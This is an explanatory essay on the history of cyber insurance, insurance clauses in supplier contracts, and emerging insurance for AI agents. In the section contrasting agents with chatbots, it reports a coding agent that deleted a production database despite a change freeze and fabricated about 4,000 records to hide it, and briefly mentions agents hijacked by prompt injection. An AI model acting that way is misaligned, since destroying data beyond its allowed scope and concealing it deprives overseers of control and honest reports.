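# How cyber insurance became a condition of enterprise contracts, and whether insurance for AI agents could follow

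## What do a cyber policy, an AI policy and an insurance clause in a contract do?

Cyber insurance covers losses from data breaches, ransomware and other failures of computer security. Companies buy it to protect their own money, and some because a customer will not sign a contract without it. AI insurance, which is newer, expressly covers losses that an AI system causes through its outputs or actions. Its first buyers include companies that let software send payments, answer customers and change files. An insurance clause in a contract requires one party, usually the supplier, to hold a policy of a given kind and size.

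A hypothetical company of thirty people sells appointment-scheduling software to clinics. A hospital group wants the software, and its lawyers send a contract that requires the supplier to hold $5 million of cyber insurance and to prove it with a certificate of insurance, a short document showing that a policy exists, with its dates and limits. According to *Cyberinsurance Requirements in Tech Transactions*, a guide for contract negotiators from the law firm Morgan Lewis, limits of $2 million to $5 million are not uncommon for small and medium suppliers, and larger or riskier ones may face demands for $10 million or more.

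The hospital group wants the supplier to be insured because a company of thirty people may not have the money to keep a contractual promise to pay for any harm it causes. The policy backs that promise with an insurer's money. A certificate is weak proof of this because it leaves out most of the policy's wording, so some customers ask to read the policy or to become an "additional insured", a party with its own rights under the supplier's policy.

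The supplier pays a premium for the policy, say $20,000 a year. It also bears the first part of a covered loss, called the retention, which might be $50,000. The insurer pays covered losses above that, up to the limit of $5 million. If a breach costs $6 million, the supplier pays the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the supplier pays the remaining $950,000. This assumes a "self-insured retention", which the glossary in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) places outside the limit. That report is useful, but its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. The limit is typically an aggregate for the whole policy period, so the insurer would pay nothing for a second breach in the same year. Many policies also have sub-limits, which are lower limits for particular kinds of loss.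 A supplier with $5 million on its certificate might have only a fraction of that for ransom payments.

The $6 million would include two kinds of loss. First-party losses are the supplier's own costs for investigators, lawyers, letters to patients and restoring data, plus its lost income. Third-party losses are what others claim from the supplier and the cost of defending against those claims. The Chicago Fed's *The Growth and Challenges of Cyber Insurance* (2019) likens third-party cover to a doctor's malpractice insurance. Just as a malpractice policy is not health insurance for the patient, the supplier's liability cover does not pay for the hospital group's losses from the breach if the supplier is not legally responsible for them.

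Liability cover for cyber losses is usually claims-made, which means that the policy in force when somebody makes a claim applies, whatever the date of the mistake. General liability policies are more often "occurrence" policies, under which the date of the harm determines which policy applies. Claims-made policies commonly exclude wrongful acts from before a "retroactive date", and the standard cyber form reproduced in PropertyCasualty360 (2021) contains such a date. For first-party losses, the policy that applies can depend on when the company discovers the breach. In a worked example from PropertyCasualty360 (2021), hackers enter a company's systems in April 2018, the company finds out in February 2021, and the 2021 policy determines the cover. A breach during the hospital contract may therefore come to light after the contract has ended and the supplier has let its insurance lapse. Morgan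 Lewis advises the parties to agree in advance how long the supplier must keep the policy after the contract ends.

### Which policy pays for which loss

The scheduling company probably holds other insurance already. A general liability policy, the standard business policy, covers claims by others over injury, property damage and advertising. A technology errors and omissions policy covers a technology supplier against claims that its product or service failed a customer. Suppose three things go wrong: a thief copies the patient database, a software fault cancels a week of appointments at the hospital group, and an AI system that pays the company's bills sends $80,000 to the wrong firm. The usual coverage for each is shown below, but it always depends on the wording of the particular policy.

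| Loss | General liability | Technology errors and omissions | Cyber | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen database | Usually no | Possibly, if a customer blames the product | Yes | Only if an AI system exposed the data |
| Failed product | Only for injury or property damage | Yes | Only if a security failure was the cause | Only if an AI system was at fault |
| Mistaken payment of the company's own money | No | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the event fits the policy's definition |

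Insurers designed cyber policies for events such as the theft of a database. NCIGF (2026), the association of the funds that pay policyholders' claims when an insurer fails, describes cyber insurance as first-party and third-party protection against data breaches, network intrusions, ransomware, business interruption and related events. Woods and Wolff recount in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* that insurers went to court to keep such losses out of older kinds of policy.

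When a product fails, it can be unclear which of two policies covers the loss. If a hospital's data leaks from a supplier's software, the hospital can blame bad security or a bad product, and a supplier with a separate insurer for each may find them disputing which should pay. Some insurers sell both covers together for this reason. Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, offers a combined policy with limits of up to $5 million to companies with revenue of up to $250 million, according to FF News.

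The mistaken payment fits the older policies worst. General liability and errors and omissions policies pay for claims by outsiders, and no outsider has a claim here because the company lost its own money. Some cyber policies cover payments that a criminal tricks an employee into making, but this payment involved neither a criminal nor a break-in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported in August that cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack and when cover should pay, and that AI agents have raised new questions about both.

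An AI policy is triggered by a different event. Cowbell announced one in November 2026, for sale from January 1, 2027, that pays after an "AI Incident". Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the term includes an AI tool exceeding its authorized scope, acting without required approval or producing inaccurate output, and that the cover can include funds the company fails to recover. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's own examples, which closely resembles the $80,000 mistake. An accounts-payable agent misreads which invoices have approval and, with no human sign-off, releases duplicate payments and payments for cancelled orders. A supplier that received some of these payments then goes into liquidation, and part of the money is lost.

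If the scheduling company had instead sold the paying agent to the hospital group, and the agent had sent the group's money astray, the hospital group would have a claim against the scheduling company, which would look first to its errors and omissions policy. That policy may not mention AI at all. When a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk by name, any cover it provides for that risk is called "silent coverage", and nobody can be sure the cover exists until a claim tests it. Daniel Woods, a researcher at the cyber insurer Coalition, says in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that errors and omissions cover may extend to some incorrect answers from chatbots.

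An AI policy doesn't settle every case either. *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026) reports an example from Raja Hassan Fayyaz of Shufti, which sells software for verifying agents. An agent with authority to make payments of up to $5,000 sends $4,000 that the account's owner never meant to send. The agent stayed within its authority and needed no further approval, so two of the plainest parts of Cowbell's definition would not apply, and a claim would probably depend on whether an unwanted payment is an "inaccurate output".

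### Who sells the policy and who pays the claim

The scheduling company would normally go to a broker, who advises the buyer, helps with the application and collects offers from insurers. The insurer, or carrier, receives the premium and is responsible for paying claims. Often a managing general agent works between the broker and the carrier. This firm underwrites with the carrier's capital, deciding whom to accept, on what terms and at what price, and it sometimes handles claims as well. Such firms are common in new kinds of insurance, where the carrier may lack technical staff. After ransomware became their largest source of losses from 2018 onward, some cyber insurers in effect outsourced their underwriting to technically skilled managing general agents, according to Woods and Wolff. The combined policy that Cowbell sells is arranged in the same way, with another company, Obsidian, as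 the carrier.

Cowbell sells its AI policy through wholesale brokers, who deal with the buyer's broker rather than the buyer. The policy is "non-admitted", meaning that state insurance regulators have not approved its wording and prices. Needing approval makes it harder for an insurer to experiment, so a non-admitted policy suits a product whose wording the insurer expects to revise.

Insurers buy insurance too, from reinsurers. Under a quota-share contract, the two split premiums and losses in a fixed proportion. Under an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays when the insurer's losses across its whole portfolio pass an agreed amount. Reinsurance matters most for correlated losses, in which a shared cause, such as the failure of a cloud provider they all use, hits many policyholders at once. A large buyer may need a higher limit than any one insurer will offer. Its broker then builds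 a "tower", in which one insurer covers, say, the first $10 million above the retention and others cover successive layers above that.

An insurer judges its performance by its loss ratio, which is claims costs divided by premiums. An insurer that collects $10 million and pays $6 million in claims has a loss ratio of 60%, and the other $4 million has to cover commissions, salaries and reinsurance before there is any profit. Bad years tend to bring a hard market, in which insurance is expensive and insurers are strict about whom they accept. Prices fall and terms loosen in a soft market, when capital is plentiful and insurers compete for customers.

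### What separates an AI agent from a chatbot

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending payments or changing files, rather than only producing text. A chatbot without tools causes harm when someone believes what it says. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, the customer relied on it, and a tribunal made the airline honor the promised discount. An agent can cause harm directly. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with another case, in which a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS Software in April 2026.

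The difference between a chatbot and an agent changes what an insurer has to assess. A person has a chance to notice a wrong answer on a screen, but some of an agent's actions are irreversible, as *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The paper adds that AI providers often disclaim liability for consequential losses, which leaves the user to bear them. The same underlying model is also a much larger risk when it can empty a bank account than when it can only read a calendar, so an underwriter has to ask about permissions and approvals as well as accuracy. Cowbell looks in particular at how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have, and what controls govern their use. The line between chatbot and agent is not sharp, since a customer-service chatbot becomes an agent once its owner lets it issue refunds.

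Trout and colleagues argue that agent risk differs in kind from both cyber risk and errors and omissions risk. An agent takes open-ended instructions, whereas conventional business software has a bounded purpose and usually gives the same result for the same input. An attacker can hijack an agent with ordinary sentences hidden in an email or a web page, a technique called prompt injection. Employees fall for deceptive emails too, but a single update to a widely used model can spread a defect to every agent built on it. A company that sells AI insurance has reason to stress how poorly older policies fit, but the contrast with conventional software seems right.

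James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, puts less weight on new categories. Li's paper, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, assigns hypothetical mishaps to existing types of policy. An agent that leaks its login credentials falls under cyber insurance, and one that emails a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant falls under errors and omissions. Li worries about evidence, because agents do not behave the same way each time and leave a thin record of what they did and why. This makes their losses hard to price and, presumably, hard to investigate.

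### Moral hazard, adverse selection and the two main questions

Moral hazard is the tendency of policyholders to take more risk when an insurer will bear part of any loss. For example, a company insured against mistaken payments might let its AI agent pay larger bills without human approval.

Adverse selection occurs when an insurer attracts mainly bad risks, because careful applicants find the uniform price too high and stay away. An insurer that cannot tell well-controlled AI agents from poorly controlled ones will end up insuring too many of the poorly controlled ones.

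Retentions help reduce moral hazard because the policyholder still bears part of each loss. Questionnaires, audits and technical tests help reduce adverse selection if they reveal how an applicant really works. For AI they often do not, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers cannot see which models their clients run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist.

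AI insurance might spread as cyber insurance did, with customers refusing to sign suppliers that lack it. According to the Institute for Law & AI, one reason is that young AI vendors face large customers who cannot easily judge an unproven technology, and proof of insurance is one way to win their trust. The spread of insurance would not necessarily reduce harm. To make it do so, AIUC combines a published standard for agents, AIUC-1, with independent audits and insurance priced by how safe the agent is, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company launched. This would give vendors a financial reason to build safer agents, but only if audits can tell safe agents from unsafe ones and the price differences are large enough for vendors to care about. Otherwise, insurance would change who pays for an agent's mistakes without much changing how many it makes.

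## Why did companies start buying cyber insurance?

Cyber insurance began when Steven Haase, an insurance agent in Atlanta, could not find a policy for a client. Around 1995, his agency insured technology companies, including one that had invented online banking, bought a bank and begun to run its business over the internet. The company had property, auto and directors' insurance, but the data it now held put it at risk of large new losses. According to *What Agent Who Wrote First Cyber Policy Thinks About Cyber Insurance Now* (Wells, 2018), Haase found no insurer willing to cover these losses, partly because nobody had a good method for preventing or controlling them. Then a friend who ran a division of the insurer AIG mentioned having to create a new product that year. AIG launched Haase's policy, called Internet Security Liability, on April 15, 1997.

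The first sellers of cyber insurance disagreed about what would go wrong. As Woods and Wolff recount, an executive at Chubb expected claims over what companies published online. Ty Sagalow at AIG wanted to cover income lost in a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. A team at the broker Marsh combined cover for downtime from hacking, fraud and viruses with some protection against privacy claims. Marsh's combination was the closest of the three to a modern cyber policy.

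AIG had no past claims to base a price on, so Sagalow's team treated an attack like a fire, assuming that a client could prove its lost income in the same way. They then asked technology executives how long an outage might last and how often one might happen. Sagalow later called the result "a complete guess". A wrong guess about frequency could leave the price far too low. An insurer that expects a client to lose $1 million once every twenty years needs $50,000 a year to cover claims, but if the attacks come every five years, it needs $200,000 a year.

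The guess made money for AIG, which reportedly sold $100 million of the insurance around the turn of the century at a loss ratio of 11%. That is weak evidence that AIG understood the risk, since it may have overcharged or not yet had a bad year. But coverage limits were low and there were few policies, so a large insurer could absorb the losses if it was wrong, and each claim would improve its data.

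Buyers had less reason to hurry. Many insurers at first required an independent security assessment of every applicant, which was slow and expensive, according to a 2007 Insurance Journal article by Toby Merrill, an underwriter at the insurer ACE. A company that lost its customers' data could also often avoid telling them, and customers who never heard of a theft could not sue.

### How notification laws turned a hidden theft into a bill

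In April 2002 a hacker broke into the computers of California's payroll department, which held the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 state employees. InformationWeek reports that the employees did not find out for two months, and it traces the state's breach notification law to this incident. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), is usually called SB 1386. The governor approved it that September, and it took effect on July 1, 2003.

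SB 1386 applied to any business operating in California that held a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number and its access code. If the data was unencrypted and the business reasonably believed that an unauthorized person had acquired it, the business had to tell every affected California resident without unreasonable delay. A company that stored the data on someone else's behalf had to tell the owner immediately. If someone stole unencrypted Social Security numbers that the scheduling company in the earlier example held for the hospital group, the company would have to tell the hospital group, which would then have to notify the patients at its own expense.

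After a breach, a company first has to find out whose data the thief took, which usually means paying investigators and lawyers. It then has to notify those people. At 50 cents a letter, a mailing to 400,000 people costs $200,000. If notification would cost more than $250,000, or more than 500,000 people were affected, SB 1386 let the company skip the letters. It instead had to email the people whose addresses it had, post a notice on its website, and notify major statewide media, which made the breach public.

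SB 1386 let customers sue if a company injured them by violating the law, for example by keeping a breach secret. Even a company that complied by notifying everyone promptly could face claims on other grounds, such as negligence, because its letters alerted thousands of people to the breach. The law firm Littler warned employers that they might face class actions, because one breach can affect so many people.

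The law became famous in 2005 through ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal information. ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians that criminals had obtained their data. It agreed to notify everyone else after attorneys general from 19 states pressed it to. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005), California's privacy chief, Joanne McNabb, said of the company, "They wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody." By April, 26 states were considering notification proposals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Six States Enact Personal Information Security Breach Notification Laws* (2005) reported in May that most of the new laws resembled California's. By the start of 2007, Merrill counted 33 states that had followed California.

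Reported breaches rose from 107 in 2005 to 329 in 2006. Merrill, who worked for a company that sold cyber insurance, attributed most of the reports to the new laws, so the increase does not show that theft tripled. For a company deciding whether to buy insurance, though, the reported breaches were the ones that cost money. Merrill put cyber premiums at $250 million to $300 million for 2005 and about $500 million a year later, but did not say whether these were US or world figures. Over the same period, insurers added cover for notification letters, public relations and breaches of privacy regulations. Merrill also mentioned other reasons for buying insurance, including the growth of online sales and customers who wanted proof of insurance.

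The policies' coverage provides better evidence of the laws' influence. Woods and Wolff cite a study of policies filed with state regulators, the earliest from 2007. It found that the policies typically paid for notification, legal defense, settlements and regulatory penalties, but covered lost income and ransom payments less consistently. Insurers had largely abandoned Sagalow's original idea and were selling protection against the costs of a data breach.

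North America accounts for about two thirds of world cyber premiums. In *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Currat, Perry and Yong (2026) attribute this share to early breach notification laws and to exclusions in other commercial policies. They also find that the average claim costs less in Europe, where there is less privacy litigation. A legal duty to notify people of a breach probably creates more demand for insurance in countries where those people often sue.

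### How insurers took data losses out of older policies

A company facing such a lawsuit would look first to its general liability policy. Two parts of the policy seemed relevant. One covered damage to other people's property, and a company could argue that lost data was property. The other covered "personal and advertising injury", which included publishing material that violated someone's privacy.

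Insurers closed off the property argument first. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, changed its general liability form in 2001 to state that electronic data is not tangible property, and added an exclusion for lost or corrupted data in 2004. The privacy argument lasted longer. After hackers stole data from Sony's PlayStation Network in 2011, Sony asked its general liability insurers, including Zurich, to defend it against class actions. A New York trial court sided with the insurers in February 2014, holding that the policy covered only publication by the policyholder, not by hackers. Sony appealed, but the parties settled in 2015 before the appeals court ruled.

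In May 2014 the Insurance Services Office introduced an exclusion for claims arising from access to or disclosure of confidential or personal information, regardless of who had published it. It also excluded the associated costs of notification, investigation and public relations. A company whose policy included this exclusion no longer had an arguable claim for a data breach. If it wanted that protection, it had to buy it separately, often from the same insurers.

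Separate cyber policies did not cover everything that standard policies excluded. In Claims Journal (2015), Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers had been excluding infrastructure damage caused by cyberattacks from standard property and general liability policies. Most cyber insurers were also reluctant to cover physical damage from hacking, because they had almost no data on what it would cost. A factory owner could therefore lose this cover under a property policy and be unable to buy it in a cyber policy.

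### The Target breach and NotPetya

In late 2013, thieves stole payment card data from the US retailer Target. Target had about $100 million of cyber insurance. According to Woods and Wolff, it had assembled this coverage from several insurers after others turned it away. Target reported in its 2016 annual report that the breach had cost a total of $292 million, of which insurance covered $90 million. Other large companies could see that they might bear most of the loss from a breach even if they tried hard to insure themselves.

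Insurers learned that a single retailer could use up nearly all the cover a group of insurers had sold it, and many reduced what they would offer. Before the breach, a company might have combined policies from several insurers to get $300 million to $350 million of cover. In 2014 it could often get no more than about $250 million. The breach also gave large companies a reason to want higher limits, which were now harder to buy.

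NotPetya exposed a different problem in June 2017. This destructive software spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and wiped their computers. According to Currat and colleagues, about 85% of the insured losses were claimed under property policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded cyber attacks, which the industry calls "silent cyber". Property insurers had collected no premium for this risk, and many did not know how much of it they held. The losses were also correlated, because a single piece of software had caused them all.

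The policyholders struggled to collect on silent cover. By 2019 the disputes had reached the courts and drawn regulators' attention (Banham, 2019). The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers cited an exclusion for hostile or warlike action, because the US and British governments had blamed Russia's military for the attack. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in May 2023, almost six years after the loss, and the remaining insurers settled the following January.

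Lloyd's of London, the insurance market where many cyber insurers operate, issued a bulletin in 2019 that required every policy to state clearly whether it covered cyber losses. New standard clauses removed cyber risks from property policies, and some insurers then began selling separate cover for physical damage from cyberattacks. Silent cyber has shrunk since then but still exists. In a 2022 stress test by the UK's insurance regulator, it made up about 7% of gross losses in each scenario, well below the 2019 level. In Bermuda, a large reinsurance center, half of insurance groups still report some exposure to it.

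Clearer wording can also reduce cover. Lloyd's later issued guidance on excluding state-backed attacks from cyber policies themselves, and courts may not yet have ruled on that wording. A company that lost silent cover under its other policies and bought a cyber policy instead might find that none of them would pay for another attack like NotPetya.

The attacks of this period still seem to have drawn in new buyers. AIG's *Cyber insurance claims* (2018) reported that purchases grew substantially after a wave of ransomware and denial-of-service attacks, and that interest increased among companies outside the usual customer base. Marsh JLT Specialty (2019) reported that nearly 40% of Marsh's clients bought cyber policies, after the number doubled in five years. Both firms sell cyber insurance, and Marsh's clients are not a random sample of businesses. Insurers were keen to sell policies because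 cyber insurance was still unusually profitable. In 2018 the median loss ratio on US cyber insurance was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally, according to an Aon report that Woods and Wolff cite.

### How big the market is, and who buys

The best US figures come from insurers' filings, which the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators, compiles each year. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* covers 2020 to 2024, and *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) gives the total for 2025. World figures are industry estimates. The table's figures for 2013 and 2023 come from *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024). Those for the last two years come from the reinsurer Munich Re, as quoted by Currat and colleagues and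 by Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

| Year | US premiums | World premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No comparable figure | Under $1.5 billion |
| 2020 | $4.1 billion | No comparable figure |
| 2022 | $9.7 billion | No comparable figure |
| 2023 | $9.8 billion | About $15 billion |
| 2024 | $9.1 billion | $15.3 billion |
| 2025 | $9.5 billion | Above $16 billion |

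Early estimates of the world market are rough. A presentation to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) put it at $1.8 billion in 2013 and $4.0 billion in 2016, about 80% of it in the US. The NAIC's filings show that US premiums have not reached $10 billion in any year through 2025, so the recent US total of about $16.6 billion given by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey is too high. Their number is close to recent estimates for the whole world and is probably a world figure.

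Premiums are a poor guide to how many companies buy cyber insurance. Between 2020 and 2022, the premiums of US-based cyber insurers rose from $2.75 billion to $7.26 billion, while the number of policies fell slightly, from 4.02 million to 3.91 million. The average premium per policy rose from about $690 to about $1,860. Some of this increase may reflect larger policies, but much of it came from existing customers paying higher prices after a surge in ransomware.

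Policy counts, by contrast, can overstate growth. The number of policies rose 33% in 2025, to 5.84 million, but most of the new ones were endorsements that add a little cyber cover to another business policy. Hemenway (2026), in *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*, reports that endorsements make up more than half of all policies but only 4% of premiums. US-based insurers collected about $380 million more in premiums in 2025 than in 2024, but the insurer Beazley alone accounts for roughly that amount because it moved business from an offshore company to a US one. After adjusting for this, the rating agency AM Best called the market basically flat, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Prices were falling, however, so flat premiums could still have bought more cover.

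The share of companies with cyber insurance depends heavily on their size. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* gives these worldwide estimates for 2026:

| Company size | Share with cyber insurance |
|---|---|
| Very small | 5–10% |
| Small and medium | 10–20% |
| Mid-market | 40–50% |
| Large | 60–70% |

Swiss Re estimates that large US companies buy cyber cover with an average limit of about $120 million, somewhat more than Target had in 2013. Over the past five years, about ten losses a year would have exceeded that limit. Swiss Re is a reinsurer and gains when companies buy more cover, but its count of large losses is a fair reason to doubt that even the best-insured companies have enough. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses. That figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because estimates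 of those losses range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year.

Currat and colleagues attribute the shortage of cover more to weak demand than to a lack of willing insurers. Small companies also have to notify people of breaches, and ransomware gangs attack them too. Yet at most one in five buys cyber insurance, even after several years of falling prices. Fear of its own losses has usually not been enough to make a business the size of the scheduling company buy cover.

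## Why did customers begin to require cyber insurance from their suppliers?

By the mid-2000s, a company could lose its customers' data through a breach at an outside firm. Businesses were outsourcing web hosting, credit card processing, call centers, document storage and data warehousing, according to Toby Merrill's January 2007 article in Insurance Journal. If one of those providers had a breach, notification laws still required the data's owner to tell the people affected. Merrill wrote that companies were spending more time checking their providers' security, and that many customers had begun to require proof of insurance for privacy breaches. The practice had therefore started by January 2007, but it is unclear how common it was then because Merrill gave no figures.

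Checking a supplier's security gives a customer limited protection, because the customer does not run the supplier's systems. Ari Vared of the broker CyberPolicy.com said in an interview for S&P Global's *Underwriters, brokers making strides to remove ambiguity around cyber coverage* that a third party that connects to a company's network brings a risk the company cannot control through its own security measures. Customers therefore try to make the supplier pay for any harm. The University of Washington's *IT Special Terms and Cyber Liability Rider* (2020) states that the contractor is in the best position to control how it does the work, so the parties intend to hold it accountable for security.

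Customers usually protect themselves with an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to pay the other's losses from specified events. In a sample vendor agreement from the insurer Beazley, the vendor promises to reimburse the customer for all expenses, legal fees, fines and damages from a breach. The next clause requires the vendor to carry professional liability and cyber insurance, and leaves the limit blank. Beazley sells cyber insurance and gains from the second clause, but the insurance also helps the vendor pay what it promised in the first. If a supplier with $100,000 in the bank and no insurance promises to pay $50 million, the customer can collect only $100,000.

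The supplier then has a reason to make the same demand of its own suppliers. If the scheduling company has promised to pay for a breach of the hospital group's data, it may have to pay for mistakes by the firm that hosts its database or the contractor that answers its support calls. It will want an indemnity from each of them, and insurance to back it. Some customers address subcontractors in their own contract with the supplier. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Insurance requirements for technology contracts* applies to "vendors and/or its subcontractors", and a clause collected in Law Insider's *Network Security and Privacy Liability* makes the length of the cover depend on the contractor's subcontractors too. A company of thirty people can impose such terms on a small contractor, but probably not on a large cloud provider that sells to small customers on its own standard terms.

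Large companies have particular reason to worry about suppliers. Delinea's *Identity Security Controls Become Non-Negotiable for Coverage* (2025) surveyed more than 750 security leaders. Among those whose companies had made cyber claims, 29% named suppliers or vendors as a factor in the incident, more than named any other factor. The figure was 39% among organizations with revenue above $10 billion.

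### What a customer can recover after a breach

Suppose that a supplier earns $400,000 a year from one customer and has $2 million in assets. A breach at the supplier costs that customer $6 million. Their contract has an indemnity clause and a liability cap, which limits how much the supplier can owe. In the table, the supplier is responsible for the whole loss, and its policy, if it has one, covers the claim.

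| Contract terms | Supplier owes | Customer recovers | Customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $400,000 | $400,000 | $5.6 million |
| $5 million cap, no insurance | $5 million | $2 million at most | $4 million at least |
| $5 million cap, $5 million policy | $5 million | $5 million | $1 million |

Under the lowest cap, the supplier owes only $400,000, which it can pay from its own assets. Insurance would not increase the customer's recovery, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder owes. If a customer requires a $5 million policy but accepts a cap of one year's fees, the policy mostly protects the supplier.

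Raising the cap to $5 million without insurance lets the customer claim much more without adding much to what it could recover. The $2 million in the table is optimistic because the supplier would have to hand over everything it owns, and in a bankruptcy the customer would share those assets with landlords, lenders and employees.

With the policy in place, the supplier pays its retention, say $50,000, and the insurer pays the other $4.95 million. The supplier also stays in business, which makes it more willing to agree to the higher cap, so negotiators tend to settle the cap and the amount of insurance together. Morgan Lewis suggests asking whether the supplier should carry at least as much insurance as it could owe under the contract, or whether the customer should accept a cap equal to the insured amount.

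The $5 million cap is worth much less to each customer if the supplier has ten such customers and the breach hits all of them. Each loses $6 million and has a contractual right to $5 million, so the supplier owes $50 million. The policy limit is an aggregate, so the insurer pays only $5 million across all ten claims. With all the supplier's assets added, $7 million is available, or $700,000 per customer if they share it equally. In practice, customers that settle early may get more and the others less. Had all ten accepted a cap of a year's fees, the supplier would have owed $4 million and the policy could have paid nearly all of it. Each customer would have received $400,000, at most $300,000 less than an equal share under the higher cap.

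A certificate showing $5 million would look the same to all ten customers. Some contracts try to address this. One in the public records of the City of Santa Ana requires the contractor to buy more insurance immediately if claims reduce an aggregate limit below $2 million. The clause appears with the general liability requirements, just before a separate $2 million minimum for cyber insurance. A supplier would find it hard to comply after a serious breach, when it may have little cash and insurers have good reason to refuse to cover it.

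### What an insurance clause requires

The University of Nevada, Reno uses a clause that is a public and fairly detailed example. It requires technology suppliers to have errors and omissions insurance, which must include cyber cover if they connect to the university's systems or hold its sensitive information. The university specifies cover for data theft, malicious code, denial-of-service attacks, regulatory fines, the cost of notifying people, and credit monitoring. It also wants the supplier to stay covered if someone else within its organization deliberately causes harm, for example if an employee steals data to sell.

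Whose costs the policy pays matters as much as which kinds of cost it covers. Before a supplier's liability insurance pays a customer's expenses, the customer may spend years establishing that the supplier is legally responsible for them. To avoid this delay, the Maine Department of Education's *Data Breach Insurance Statement* (2021) requires a policy that pays for investigation, notification, public relations and credit monitoring whether the department or its provider incurs the cost, even if no law requires the notification. A supplier may need to add an endorsement to its policy to meet this requirement.

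The range Morgan Lewis published in 2025, $2 million to $5 million for small and medium suppliers, remains a reasonable benchmark for coverage limits. Sample clauses on Law Insider, a library of contract wording, go as low as $1 million. Limits in public contracts also vary. Reno requires at least $5 million even for contracts worth less than $1 million, and its risk managers set higher limits for critical services and larger contracts. Maine sets the limit by the number of records the provider holds, which is sensible because a small contract can involve a large database, and notification costs depend on how many people the company must notify.

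The insurer also has to be able to pay, so Reno accepts only insurers rated at least A by AM Best. Morgan Lewis advises checking that the policy applies worldwide, because a breach may occur outside the country where the supplier bought the policy. In some countries, cyber insurance may be scarce or much more expensive than in the US, so a clause written for American suppliers may be unrealistic there.

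Because most cyber liability cover is claims-made, the clause also has to deal with breaches that are discovered after the contract ends. Reno requires suppliers with claims-made cover to keep it for two years after the university accepts the work. A clause on Law Insider requires three years but lets the supplier instead buy a "tail", an extension for reporting later claims about earlier events. Even three years may be too short when the data includes medical records or Social Security numbers.

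A customer also needs to know if the insurance will end early, so clauses commonly require notice, often thirty days ahead. Notice is more reliable if an endorsement to the policy requires the insurer to give it, because a supplier that has stopped paying its premiums may not tell its customers. Morgan Lewis adds a deadline for the supplier to report claims, or circumstances that could lead to claims.

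Finally, Reno wants to be an additional insured, which helps if an affected student sues the university over a supplier's mistake. But liability policies often exclude claims by one insured party against another, so a customer that joins the policy might lose cover for its own claim against the supplier. Reno therefore requires an amendment that lets it bring such a claim. Adding an insured does not usually increase the policy's limit, so the university would still share the $5 million with the supplier and its other customers.

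### What a certificate does not prove

A certificate of insurance describes a policy as of the certificate's issue date. The standard US form states that it gives the holder no rights. A supplier could present an accurate certificate in January, exhaust the policy's limit in March and still have the certificate on file with its customers in December.

The certificate also leaves out most of the conditions under which the insurer can refuse to pay, so a customer can't tell from it which suppliers could lose their cover for lacking security controls. In Delinea's 2025 survey, 45% of organizations said a lack of security controls could void their cover, and 35% said the same of a misconfigured system. Only 8% said nothing could void it. Delinea sells identity security software, and its survey recorded what security managers believed about their policies without checking the policies themselves.

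Suppliers are often unsure what their cyber insurance covers. For *Cyber Insurance and Cyber Defenses 2024* (2024), Sophos asked IT and security leaders at 4,498 insured organizations what their policies covered. Only 47% said they knew their policy covered breach notification, and another 43% thought it did but were not certain. Their companies may have known more, since most respondents were not the people who buy insurance, which Sophos says is usually the job of finance or compliance teams.

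Even a policy that covers the breach may not cover everything the supplier promised. Many liability policies exclude obligations that exist only because the policyholder agreed to them in a contract. If the scheduling company promised to pay for a breach that was not its fault, its insurer might pay nothing toward that promise. To find such an exclusion, a customer has to read the policy and its endorsements, which is slow for a company with hundreds of suppliers.

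### How often contracts are the reason for buying

PartnerRe, a reinsurer, and Advisen, an insurance data company, annually surveyed brokers and underwriters about cyber insurance. In their *2018 Survey of Cyber Insurance Market Trends* (2018), 42% of 340 respondents ranked third-party requirements among the top three reasons for sales, which moved that reason from fourth place to third. One respondent said small companies were still very hard to sell to unless they had been close to a breach or someone required them to buy. In PartnerRe and Advisen's *Cyber Insurance* (2020), demand from boards and senior managers ranked third, but third-party requirements stayed in the top four.

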